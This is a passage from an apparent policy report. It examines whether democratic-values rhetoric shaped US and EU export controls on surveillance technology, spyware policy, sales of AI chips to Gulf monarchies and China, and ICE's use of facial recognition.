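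Exposure sometimes led to smaller changes. Kang reports that Thermo Fisher, an American biotechnology company, marketed DNA kits to Chinese police as suitable for "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and Tibetans" until the Associated Press contacted it in August 2025. The company had also promoted its products to Chinese police at conferences and trade shows that year.

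## Export controls written to protect human rights

Export rules left out much of the surveillance technology that American companies sold to Chinese police. Since 2019, the United States and the European Union have both written human rights into their export rules. If language about democratic values constrains governments, the effect should be clearer in export licensing than in speeches, because refusing a licence loses a company a sale.

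### How a licence decision works

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the main responsibility for licensing dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. An exporter first classifies its product. If the product is on the Commerce Control List, its code and the destination country determine whether the sale needs a licence. Most other goods can go to most countries without one. The exporter also has to check who the buyer is and how the buyer plans to use the product. Even an ordinary office computer may need a licence if the buyer is on the Entity List.

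Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments can review an export license application. They may approve it, attach conditions or refuse it. For buyers on the Entity List they often apply a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse unless the exporter gives them a good reason not to.

They can also have someone visit the buyer, though they rarely do so before shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year lists 1,840 checks on buyers in 73 countries, of which 54 took place before shipment. An inspector can confirm that a server is in the building named on the licence, but it is much harder to find out whose messages the police are searching with it.

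BIS considers human rights when it reviews license applications for items on the control list, as Mondaq reported in 2023. But a company does not have to apply to sell an unlisted product to a police force that is not on the Entity List, so the government does not have to review the sale.

### The Xinjiang listings

In October 2019 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List for their part in "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang (*Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List*, 2019). Twenty were police bodies and eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. American companies then needed a licence to sell them anything under US jurisdiction. BIS would presume denial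 for nearly everything, with exceptions for certain items such as protective gear against chemical or biological agents.

The listings cost suppliers such as Nvidia and Intel some business. They also held back some of China's leading AI companies, which the US government wanted to do for other reasons, so its interests and principles both favoured the listings. The same was largely true of the eleven organisations in China, Myanmar, Nicaragua and Russia that BIS added on human rights grounds in March 2023.

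A listing also restricts only what a company buys. Hikvision could keep selling cameras to any government, as long as it could build them without American parts.

The Entity List committee adds an organisation by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove one. A single department can therefore keep a company on the list even after a president loses interest in why it was added. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) counts only one removal of any kind between January 2025 and June 2026, so the Xinjiang listings almost certainly survived the change in US rhetoric.

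Licensing for listed companies became much stricter after that change, at least by BIS's account. BIS reports that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for sales to companies on the Entity List, most of them for the chipmaker SMIC and for Huawei, and that the Trump administration granted 16 in the last nine months of 2025. The rate fell from roughly 44 a month to fewer than two. BIS published the comparison to flatter the current administration, and neither SMIC nor Huawei was on the list because of Xinjiang. Still, the Biden administration approved far more of these sales than the Trump administration, even though it talked about democracy and the Trump administration talked about dominance.

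BIS added about 140 organisations to the Entity List in 2025 but none in the first half of 2026. Koren, in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, links the slowdown to the trade truce that followed President Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in October 2025. Commerce paused export control actions affecting China and suspended for a year a rule that would have extended the list to an estimated 20,000 Chinese affiliates of listed companies. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that in June 2026 the administration was holding back more than 100 listings its officials had approved, to avoid friction with Beijing. The next month, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter to BIS pointing out that the list needs constant updating because companies evade it through shell companies.

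The penalties BIS collected rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The landmark cases BIS describes involve chipmaking equipment, chip design software and servers bound for China, and none is about repression. Congress has required a yearly report on licence applications since August 2025, but according to Export Compliance Daily (2025) it covers only listed buyers in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, so it would omit applications to supply a listed spyware company in Israel or Greece.

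### The code of conduct

The Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative is the measure most closely tied to values framing. The Biden administration launched it at the first Summit for Democracy in December 2021 and published its code of conduct at the second, in March 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden Administration and International Partners Release Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative* (2023) described the code as voluntary and nonbinding. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. and International Partners Adopt New Code of Conduct for Export Controls* (2023) reports that subscribing states promise to use export controls against the misuse of technology, especially surveillance tools.

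The code is two pages long and contains six political commitments. Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), a law firm that advises exporters, left open whether the code would change American licensing at all. The same week, BIS amended its regulations to name the protection of human rights as a ground for adding organisations to the Entity List. The amendment made the legal basis clearer, but BIS had already made the Xinjiang listings without it.

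The code's membership is a better guide to how demanding it is. Thompson Hine lists 24 subscribing states, including the United States. Israel, home of the best-known spyware companies, is not among them, nor are Italy and Greece, whose spyware industries had also caused scandals. Bulgaria signed, although it had spent the previous five years licensing the kind of export the code is meant to prevent.

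Signatories can keep the promise they made in the code without refusing any sales, so it doesn't require them to give anything up. There is no published count of refusals under the code. BIS's summary of its 2025 achievements does not mention human rights.

### The European regulation

The European Union's rule grew out of concern about spyware exports, not rivalry with China. In the early 2010s researchers found European spyware in use in Egypt, Bahrain and Turkmenistan, and found that Ethiopia had used it against journalists and opposition members abroad. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) describes how campaigners then pressed for controls. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding export control agreement that now has 42 members, added "intrusion software" and network surveillance systems to its list. The European Commission proposed reforming the EU's own export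 controls in 2016. The EU adopted the reform in May 2021, and it took effect that September.

This roughly fits Schimmelfennig's theory of shaming, because exposure embarrassed governments that claimed to defend human rights. But the pressure began years before anyone spoke of an AI race, so this is evidence that human rights norms, rather than values framing, influenced those governments.

Article 5 of the regulation covers surveillance products that are not on the EU's control list. An exporter needs a licence for such a product if its national authority tells it that the product may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law. If the exporter itself knows that the product is intended for such a use, it must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Suspicion alone does not trigger these rules unless a member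 state passes a law saying that it does. A company that investigates its customers thoroughly is therefore more likely to have to report them than one that does not.

Negotiators dropped several stronger provisions. The Commission's 2016 proposal included an EU list of surveillance technologies that went beyond Wassenaar's, but member governments rejected it, partly because they feared that their exporters would lose business to competitors elsewhere. The final text requires governments to "consider" a destination's human rights record but does not require them to refuse a licence if the record is bad. The criteria for assessing that record come from the EU's common rules on arms exports, which have had mixed results. According to Social Europe's *Arms exports and human rights* (2023), in the 2010s the countries with stricter national laws sent smaller shares of their arms to states that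 were not free. But Germany's share had still risen from 2.6 to 26.2 per cent since the 1990s, and Sweden's from 4 to 34.5 per cent.

Transparency was supposed to make up for some of this. Bernd Lange, a member of the European Parliament, complained in 2018 that "hardly anyone knows which applications are submitted", and wanted governments to publish them every quarter. The regulation requires an annual report instead. In January 2024 the Commission issued guidelines, agreed with the member states, under which governments report the types of technology and the destinations separately. A reader can learn that someone applied to export intrusion software and that someone applied to export to Rwanda, but not whether it was the same application. According to Quartz (2026), the Commission told Human Rights Watch that so few companies export these products that figures combining the two might reveal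 commercial secrets.

The latest figures, in the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026), are for 2024:

| Surveillance technology exports from the EU | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences granted | 330 | 293 |
| Licences refused | 20 | 13 |
| Refusals as a share of decisions (own calculation) | 5.7% | 4.2% |

Governments refused surveillance exports somewhat more often than other dual-use exports, for which there were 487 refusals and 18,549 individual licences. The controls probably stop more sales than the refusals show, because companies may not apply for licences they expect to be refused. But licences for surveillance technology had been rising since 2020, so it is not clear that the new rule shrank the trade. Its enforcement is also hard to judge, because the 144 penalties that member states imposed in 2024 cover every kind of dual-use product.

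Human Rights Watch sent freedom of information requests to all 27 member states to fill in the gaps. Many withheld some or all of the data, but it still found Bulgarian exports to Azerbaijan and Polish exports to Rwanda, whose governments both have long records of spying on critics. The Star's *Europe exports spyware to human rights abusers, watchdog says* (2026) reports such exports from at least six member states. In a later release, Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that Bulgaria had licensed sales between 2018 and 2023 to countries likely to use the equipment for repression. A licence does not prove misuse, and police forces everywhere have lawful uses for interception systems. But a regulation intended to stop exports to governments that spy on their critics should have produced more refusals, and nobody can check from the published figures whether the right destinations were refused.

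The regulation may also have little effect on surveillance AI. Of the 320 applications in 2024, 233 were for systems that intercept telecommunications, 46 for software that monitors communications and 18 for intrusion software. The legal definition requires a product to be specially designed for covert surveillance, which fits a phone-hacking tool much better than a visible street camera with facial recognition. National authorities and the Commission decide case by case whether an unlisted product counts. The Commission was due to begin evaluating the regulation in 2026.

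### Commercial spyware

Spyware breaks into a phone and copies its contents, and the simplest kinds need no AI. It is still the hardest test of these rules, because many of its makers are in democracies and many of its customers are democratic governments. A democracy that refuses to trade in it offends an ally or gives up a tool useful to its own police.

In November 2021 BIS put NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the Pegasus spyware, on the Entity List. Governments had used Pegasus against journalists and activists around the world. In July 2023 BIS added four companies linked to Intellexa, the group behind similar spyware called Predator. They were in Greece, Hungary, Ireland and North Macedonia, according to HSToday's *Commerce Department Adds Four Entities to Entity List*. These listings are the best American evidence for the binding view because they targeted companies in friendly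 countries. However, American companies lost little, since NSO was never a large customer for American technology. The United States also had a security reason to act, because governments had used spyware against American officials.

Executive Order 14093, which President Biden signed in March 2023, went further by restricting the US government itself. It bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a significant risk of misuse by foreign governments. The order does not bar a product because an American agency might misuse it, although other laws apply to such misuse. It also directs agencies to consider whether a vendor has taken steps such as cancelling its contracts with abusive customers.

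A purchase by the Department of Homeland Security soon tested the order. In September 2024 the department's immigration enforcement agency, ICE, signed a $2 million contract with Paragon Solutions, a company founded in Israel that makes a phone-hacking tool called Graphite. The government issued a stop-work order in October, a week after the contract became public, according to Access Now, a digital rights group. This is about as close to rhetorical entrapment as the American record gets, because the administration had recently denounced spyware and halted its own agency's purchase once the public learned of it.

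In January 2025 WhatsApp revealed that someone had used Paragon's Graphite spyware to target about 90 of its users, including journalists and activists. Researchers later confirmed several victims in Italy. That August the Trump administration lifted the stop-work order on Paragon's contract. By then an American private equity firm owned the company.

ICE closed the contract on 20 January 2026, according to Wyoming Public Media's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026). But in April its acting director, Todd Lyons, told members of Congress that he had approved using a commercial spyware tool against fentanyl traffickers and foreign terrorist organisations. He had certified that it complied with Biden's order. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project records that his letter did not name the product. DHS would not say whether ICE could still use Paragon's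 tools through someone else.

In July Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026), asked how often ICE had used Graphite, against whom and on what legal authority. His staff had been asking since December 2025 without a substantive reply. 404 Media, a technology news site, sued for the contract documents and received them almost entirely blacked out.

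The order remained in force under the new administration, which did not use values language, but the agency it was meant to restrain judged its own compliance and explained that judgment to almost nobody. The contract had stopped under the previous administration, which did use such language, and resumed under the new one. This timing fits the view that values language had been a constraint, but the new administration's determination to deport more people would explain the change just as well.

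Other parts of Biden's campaign have weakened. The Treasury lifted sanctions on people linked to Intellexa, which The Record, a cybersecurity news site, called a "stark reversal". The company's Entity List entry, which dates from 2023, is a separate measure. NSO was still on that list in mid-2026 and has lobbied to get off it. In November 2025 it announced David Friedman, a former ambassador to Israel and once Trump's bankruptcy lawyer, as its new chairman, according to *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026).

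Americans were investing in the spyware industry even while Biden was denouncing it. In 2024 the United States became the largest investor in spyware by number of deals (Uren, 2025, *Good News*). Paragon's parent company, REDLattice, plans to list on the Nasdaq around the end of 2026, after the two companies earned $267 million in a year (Smalley, 2026, *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year*). One researcher told Smalley that public companies have to disclose more, but that the listing is a bad sign for anyone trying to limit the spread of spyware.

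Paragon's dealings with Italy also show that a seller may know little about how customers use its product. The company said it ended its contracts there after the authorities declined its help in finding out whether they had spied on a journalist. But Paragon has no technical way to tell whether customers misuse its software, according to Sandvik (2026), in *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London*. The company says the system stops working after about 12 hours without updates. A licence that depends on the buyer's conduct is therefore hard to police, although the seller could cut off a buyer if someone else discovered the misuse.

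European governments are not much better at policing themselves. According to *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026), victims of spyware in Europe face years of litigation and get few answers because governments treat the surveillance as a matter of national security.

### Which rules cost the exporter

The code of conduct has caused its signatories no recorded losses. The Xinjiang listings cost American suppliers some sales, but most of the damage fell on Chinese companies. The NSO and Intellexa listings hurt companies in friendly countries and strained relations with Israel more than they hurt American business. Only Biden's spyware order and the European regulation mainly restrict the governments that adopted them, or their own exporters. The order has stopped one small contract that we know of, for ten months, and the regulation led to 33 refusals in two years.

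One American rule did impose a real cost on American companies, though it had nothing to do with AI. In 2024 the Biden administration stopped most commercial exports of American firearms to 36 countries, partly because of the risk that the guns would be used in human rights abuses. BIS repealed the rule in September 2025, complaining that it had ceded "overseas markets to foreign firearms manufacturers". The Trump administration removed this limit but kept the Xinjiang listings, whose cost falls mostly on Chinese companies. Gun manufacturers are an important constituency for Republicans, so the repeal might have happened regardless of any argument about democracy. But the rules that have lasted mostly also serve American interests against China.

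## Selling advanced chips and models to governments that are not democracies

American companies design most of the chips that train and run advanced AI, so the US government has a lot of influence over which other governments can buy them. If democratic values framing constrained its decisions, a friendly autocracy would find the chips harder to get than an equally friendly democracy. Otherwise, access should depend on what the buyer does for Washington, regardless of how it treats its own citizens. The best test cases are friendly autocracies, especially the Gulf monarchies, and democracies outside America's closest alliances.

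### From the first chip controls to a ranking of countries

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted China's access to advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking machines. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials said China used these items to build weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, added that American technological leadership was "about values as well as innovation". Her superior, Alan Estevez, described his task as keeping sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security services.

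A year later BIS extended the licence requirement to other countries of concern, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. One worry was that Chinese companies would get the chips through third countries.

The most ambitious rule, known as the "diffusion" rule, came in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It would have required a licence to sell advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that divided countries into three groups. Companies from 18 favoured countries could have bought chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo would have stayed under the existing restrictions, and all other countries would have faced limits between the two.

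The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set two criteria for the favoured group. A country's government had to have measures against the diversion of chips to forbidden buyers, and its companies had to be likely to use AI in ways that served the security interests of the United States and its allies. Neither criterion mentioned elections or rights. All 18 countries in the group were democracies, including Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, but many other democracies were excluded. The framework put Switzerland, India and the NATO members Poland, Portugal and Greece in the same middle group as Saudi Arabia.

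By default, each country in the middle group could import up to 50,000 advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI work, between 2025 and 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 did not count towards this cap, and approved companies could buy up to 320,000 over two years. A government could double its national cap by signing an agreement with Washington. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said these agreements would cultivate "an international ecosystem of shared values", but the terms it listed covered export controls, clean energy and technology security.

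The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it. Exporters would have needed a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. But the rule placed no new restriction on using those models through an app or programming interface, so an autocratic government could still have paid to use them if the company agreed.

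The caps applied to Poland, a democracy, as well as to friendly autocracies, which suggests that officials were mainly worried about where the chips would end up. The caps do look like a sacrifice that values framing should produce, because they would have cost American companies sales to friendly autocracies, and officials had listed mass surveillance and the strengthening of authoritarian governments among the dangers of AI.

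### Withdrawal and a programme to sell more

On 13 May 2025, as Trump began a tour of the Gulf in Saudi Arabia, his administration announced the end of the diffusion rule, two days before companies had to comply with it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" and keep it from adversaries, but did not say what made a country trustworthy.

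In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications, and the government helps those it selects with financing and diplomacy. The order's stated purpose is to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. Proposals must name their target countries and comply with export controls, but the order sets no requirements for how those countries are governed. The Commerce Department received 238 comments when it asked for public advice on the programme that October (Federal Register, 2025).

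Under the programme, the government promotes exports that it used to control, at least to friendly countries. This fits the change from values framing to dominance framing, since a government that promises only to win has no reason to ask how its customers will use the product.

### Chips for China

American policy on selling chips to China has changed several times since 2022, although China's political system has not. In April 2025 the administration began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to stay within the earlier limits. It told Nvidia that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. By July it had agreed to let sales resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology by selling them chips that were not the best. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its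 revenue from these sales. Chinese officials then discouraged their own companies from buying the H20.

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. He presented this as good for American jobs and compatible with national security. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes the rule that followed in January 2026. BIS stopped presuming it would refuse these licences and began reviewing each application on its merits. Exporters had to show that American customers had enough supply, have the chips tested in the United States by a third party, and make sure buyers screened their own customers.

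According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), exporters also had to confirm that no banned organisation would get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale. The Entity List's human rights cases therefore have some effect, because the Xinjiang police and camera companies such as Hikvision are on the list. A Chinese police force not on the list gets less scrutiny. The buyer has to look for links to foreign militaries and to organisations on American lists, and neither law firm mentions a check for domestic surveillance.

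### Renting chips from abroad

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could get around much of this by renting computing power in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, and confirmed that view in 2014. Companies with Chinese headquarters, wherever they were located, already needed a licence to buy the chips themselves. In May 2026 BIS (2026) reminded exporters that withdrawing the diffusion rule had not changed this requirement.

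The new rule requires a licence for chips that the seller knows will go to a data centre serving companies from China or other embargoed countries on a significant scale. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips (own calculation). The official reason was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is about national security and the spread of American technology, and does not mention human rights.

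The rule also added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS said presented "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights, so companies can decide whether to supply their best models to most autocracies.

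ABC News reports that Trump suggested Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing.

### What the Gulf monarchies agreed to

During Trump's Gulf tour in May 2025, the United States and the Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by the country's national security adviser, and the rest to American companies building data centres there. The total was far above the diffusion rule's default cap, although the rule would also have let approved American companies install chips in the Emirates outside the cap.

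OpenAI's part of the campus is a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, which it is building with G42 and other companies. The first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Stargate UAE was the first project in the programme for foreign governments that OpenAI had launched two weeks earlier as a way to spread "democratic AI". The Emirates is a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties.

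The White House said the Emirates had promised to bring its national security regulations closer to America's and to prevent the diversion of American technology. It did not publish the full agreement, which could include a clause on surveillance, but officials have not described one. There are reasons to want one. In 2016 researchers found that someone had tried to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, with Pegasus spyware. Emirati authorities arrested him the following year and later sentenced him to ten years in prison for his online posts.

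Saudi Arabia's terms are similar but less generous. In November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington, the two governments signed an AI partnership that promised the kingdom American systems and required it to protect them from foreign influence. The Commerce Department then authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. It said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but it didn't mention any limit on how the Saudi or Emirati government could use AI on its own population.

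The Emirates gained still easier access to advanced chips in July 2026. Its government and approved companies, including G42 and American firms such as Amazon and xAI, could now buy them without a licence, according to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. The Commerce Department justified the change by citing decades of cooperation against Iran, the Emirates' "key role" in the war that began in February, its trade with the United States and its investments there, worth more than $1 trillion. The Emirates became the first Arab state in the group of countries that BIS trusts most with sensitive technology, according to Ata (2026), in *Major US boost for UAE*. G42 also plans to become an American company, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips* (2026), which presents the easier access as a reward for backing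 the war.

The change also removed a safeguard. Officials could use each Emirati licence application to ask how the buyer would use the chips, but they can no longer do this when the buyer is the Emirati government. Under the November rule, a seller still needs a licence if it knows that an Emirati data centre will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

The security conditions were about China, but Iran posed a more immediate danger to the campus. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the war led the Emirates to rethink the project. The country now plans several smaller, hardened sites instead of a single campus, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026).

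OpenAI has meanwhile moved from building data centres to supplying the government. In November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi, covering work that ranges from government permits to the investments of Mubadala, a state-owned fund (Stanciuc, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, 2026). The agreements also cover education, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). OpenAI had told the White House that democratic AI meant preventing governments from using the technology to amass power, and that principle obviously applies to a government that nobody can vote out. Processing permits is not surveillance, however, and residents may well benefit from faster services.

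### Five buyers compared

The table uses the categories in Freedom House's 2025 survey of political rights and civil liberties.

| Buyer | Freedom House category | Relationship with Washington | Access to advanced American chips, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Free | Treaty ally | No licence needed |
| Brazil | Free | Major non-NATO ally, but in political and trade disputes since 2025 | Licence needed, except for American-owned buyers |
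| United Arab Emirates | Not free | Defence partner that helped in the war on Iran | No licence for the government and approved companies |
| Saudi Arabia | Not free | Major non-NATO ally | Licence needed; large sales approved |
| China | Not free | Main rival | Best chips barred; H200 reviewed case by case |

The Emirati government can buy chips on much the same terms as a Japanese company, while a Brazilian company needs a licence. The buyers' political systems do not explain this difference. Alignment with the United States explains it better, but not completely, since Brazil and Saudi Arabia are both official US allies and both need licences.

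The risk of diversion and whether an American company will control the chips also seem to matter. BIS gave diversion risk as its reason for restricting Brazil. American-owned buyers are exempt from the new requirement in Brazil and the four Asian countries, and they were due to receive most of the chips in the reported Emirati agreement.

Five countries chosen for contrast can prove very little. If Switzerland replaced Brazil, both democracies in the table would buy freely, and political systems would seem to matter more. A proper test would cover every country and compare its access with its democracy rating, alliances, wealth and record on smuggling, as Beraja and colleagues did for surveillance AI. The 18 countries favoured by the diffusion rule would not separate these explanations, because they were rich as well as democratic, and nearly all were allies.

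Changes within a single country are more informative because its political system stays roughly the same. The Emirates was an autocracy both in 2023, when it needed a licence, and in July 2026, when its government stopped needing one. A new American president, large investments and a war came in between. China's access also rose and fell with trade negotiations while its government stayed as repressive as before. These changes show that a buyer's political system did not decide access at the time, although it could still have limited how far access could go.

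### The argument that China would supply them instead

The Biden and Trump administrations both believed that AI around the world should run on American technology. Biden's White House wanted it to run "on American rails", and Trump's AI Action Plan called leaving foreign demand unmet an unforced error, because buyers would turn to America's rivals.

The strongest form of the argument for selling is that the Gulf states have money, energy and a firm intention to build AI, so an American refusal would not stop them. It would give Huawei a large customer, help China set technical standards and leave Washington with no influence over the result. If American companies supply the chips, they can run many of the data centres, watch for smuggling and withhold new hardware from a government that breaks its promises. Refusal would also not free any prisoners, and it would deny ordinary residents better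 medicine and public services.

There is some evidence that offering American technology can displace Chinese alternatives. G42, an Emirati AI company, agreed under American pressure to phase out its Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

The argument that China would otherwise supply the chips is weaker on quantity. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. The reported Emirati agreement was for up to 500,000 American chips a year. China could not have supplied that many at the time, although Kessler warned that it was catching up quickly. BIS also discouraged the use of Huawei's Ascend chips by issuing guidance on their risks on the day it abandoned the diffusion rule.

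The claim that China would supply the buyer is more convincing for models than for the hardware that Washington controls, because anyone can download the best open Chinese models. A government that OpenAI refuses can run a slightly older Chinese system on its own machines within days, if it has the chips.

Even if the claim is true, it only explains why an autocrat's supplier should be American, and doesn't justify selling without conditions on surveillance. A condition might drive the buyer to China, but the Emirates accepted conditions on Chinese equipment and diversion, so at least some conditions were compatible with a sale.

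Researchers could use the November rule to test the argument. If the argument is right, buyers in Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil should order more Huawei chips over the next few years than buyers in similar countries that need no licence. The comparison would have to account for the exemption for American-owned buyers and for BIS having chosen countries where diversion was already a concern. Tender records that list losing bidders would show whether a Chinese company had offered to supply the same system, and at what scale and price.

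It would also help to know whether American sales replace Chinese ones or add to them. A repressive state that buys from both countries may have more capacity to watch its citizens. The most direct way to check the claim that American suppliers bring better rules would be to read their contracts with Gulf governments. If those contracts forbid tracking dissidents and a company has ever cut off a customer for doing it, the argument concerns democratic values as well as market share.

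## Facial recognition in American immigration enforcement

The United States has condemned the Chinese police for tracking people by their faces, which invites questions about its own officers. Those questions now mostly concern immigration enforcement. Since 2025, federal officers have been stopping people in the street, photographing them and searching government databases for their faces with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, shares the app with Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which guards the borders. Both belong to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). According to Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*, an account of research by three advocacy groups, the app's developer is NEC. The Japanese company also sold facial recognition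 cameras in Saudi Arabia.

### From a photograph to an arrest

An officer photographs someone's face with a phone app, which sends the image to a CBP system built to check travellers as they enter and leave the country. Software there converts the face to a numerical profile and compares it with the profiles of stored photographs. If there is no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingertips and search for the prints in IDENT, the government's largest biometric database.

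The app then shows possible matches, with biographical details and any order to remove the person from the country. According to Castillo's *Eyes Everywhere*, officers can also run a "Super Query", which adds linked vehicles, addresses and travel records. The officer decides whether to arrest the person, ask more questions or let them go.

According to an internal DHS privacy analysis summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, officers can use the app on anyone they encounter and on that person's associates, whatever their citizenship, and do not let people refuse.

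Unlike live facial recognition, Mobile Fortify scans only the people an officer chooses, but it searches the records of ordinary travellers instead of a watchlist.

### Why a match is only a lead

At an airport, software can compare a traveller's face with one passport photograph or with a short list of expected passengers. A street search compares a face with hundreds of millions of images, and each comparison could produce a false match. Castillo puts the number of images behind the app at 200 million. If the software confused two different people once in every 100 million comparisons, a search would return two false matches on average (own calculation, with an invented error rate).

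A stricter threshold would remove some of the wrong candidates, but it would also miss more of the right ones. Poor light and awkward angles make both mistakes more likely. If someone's photograph is not in the databases, any name returned is wrong. Even the right name does not establish a person's immigration status, because the record may be out of date.

404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* cites a CBP official's testimony that officers in one immigration raid scanned a detained woman with the app and got two different names, neither of them hers. Although a match is only a lead, ICE has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status. Advocacy groups report that ICE officials thought officers could disregard evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicated otherwise.

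In November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith rejected this reasoning in a case about local police. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). A detective in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a face match, and prosecutors dropped the charges once Osorio showed he had not been at the bank. The ruling lets his lawsuit continue but does not decide it. The case also involves a criminal arrest, while ICE mostly makes civil ones.

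### How many scans, and of whom

Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that DHS had used Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times since about June 2025. That is roughly 450 times a day (own calculation). The figure counts uses, so it does not show how many people officers scanned or how often the app was wrong.

Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports, based on federal records, that the app draws on government databases holding more than 1.2 billion face images. Bloomberg and Castillo may be counting different databases. Bloomberg's figure would raise the number of wrong candidates in the example above from two to twelve. Bloomberg also reports that officers have used these images on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants.

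DHS keeps the photographs and fingerprints for 15 years, even if they match nothing and the person is a citizen. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* describes what Illinois and Chicago say happened to some of those people. Jesus Gutierrez, a Chicago resident, told officers he was a citizen but had no identification on him. They handcuffed him, put him in an unmarked car, and released him after a scan confirmed his citizenship. Outside a high school in Aurora, a Border Patrol agent asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?", then pointed a phone at a teenager who said he was a citizen.

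The scan probably shortened Gutierrez's detention, which is a benefit to someone without papers. But the officers had already detained him, and being able to check anyone's identity quickly gives them less reason to be careful about whom they stop.

### Palantir's tools

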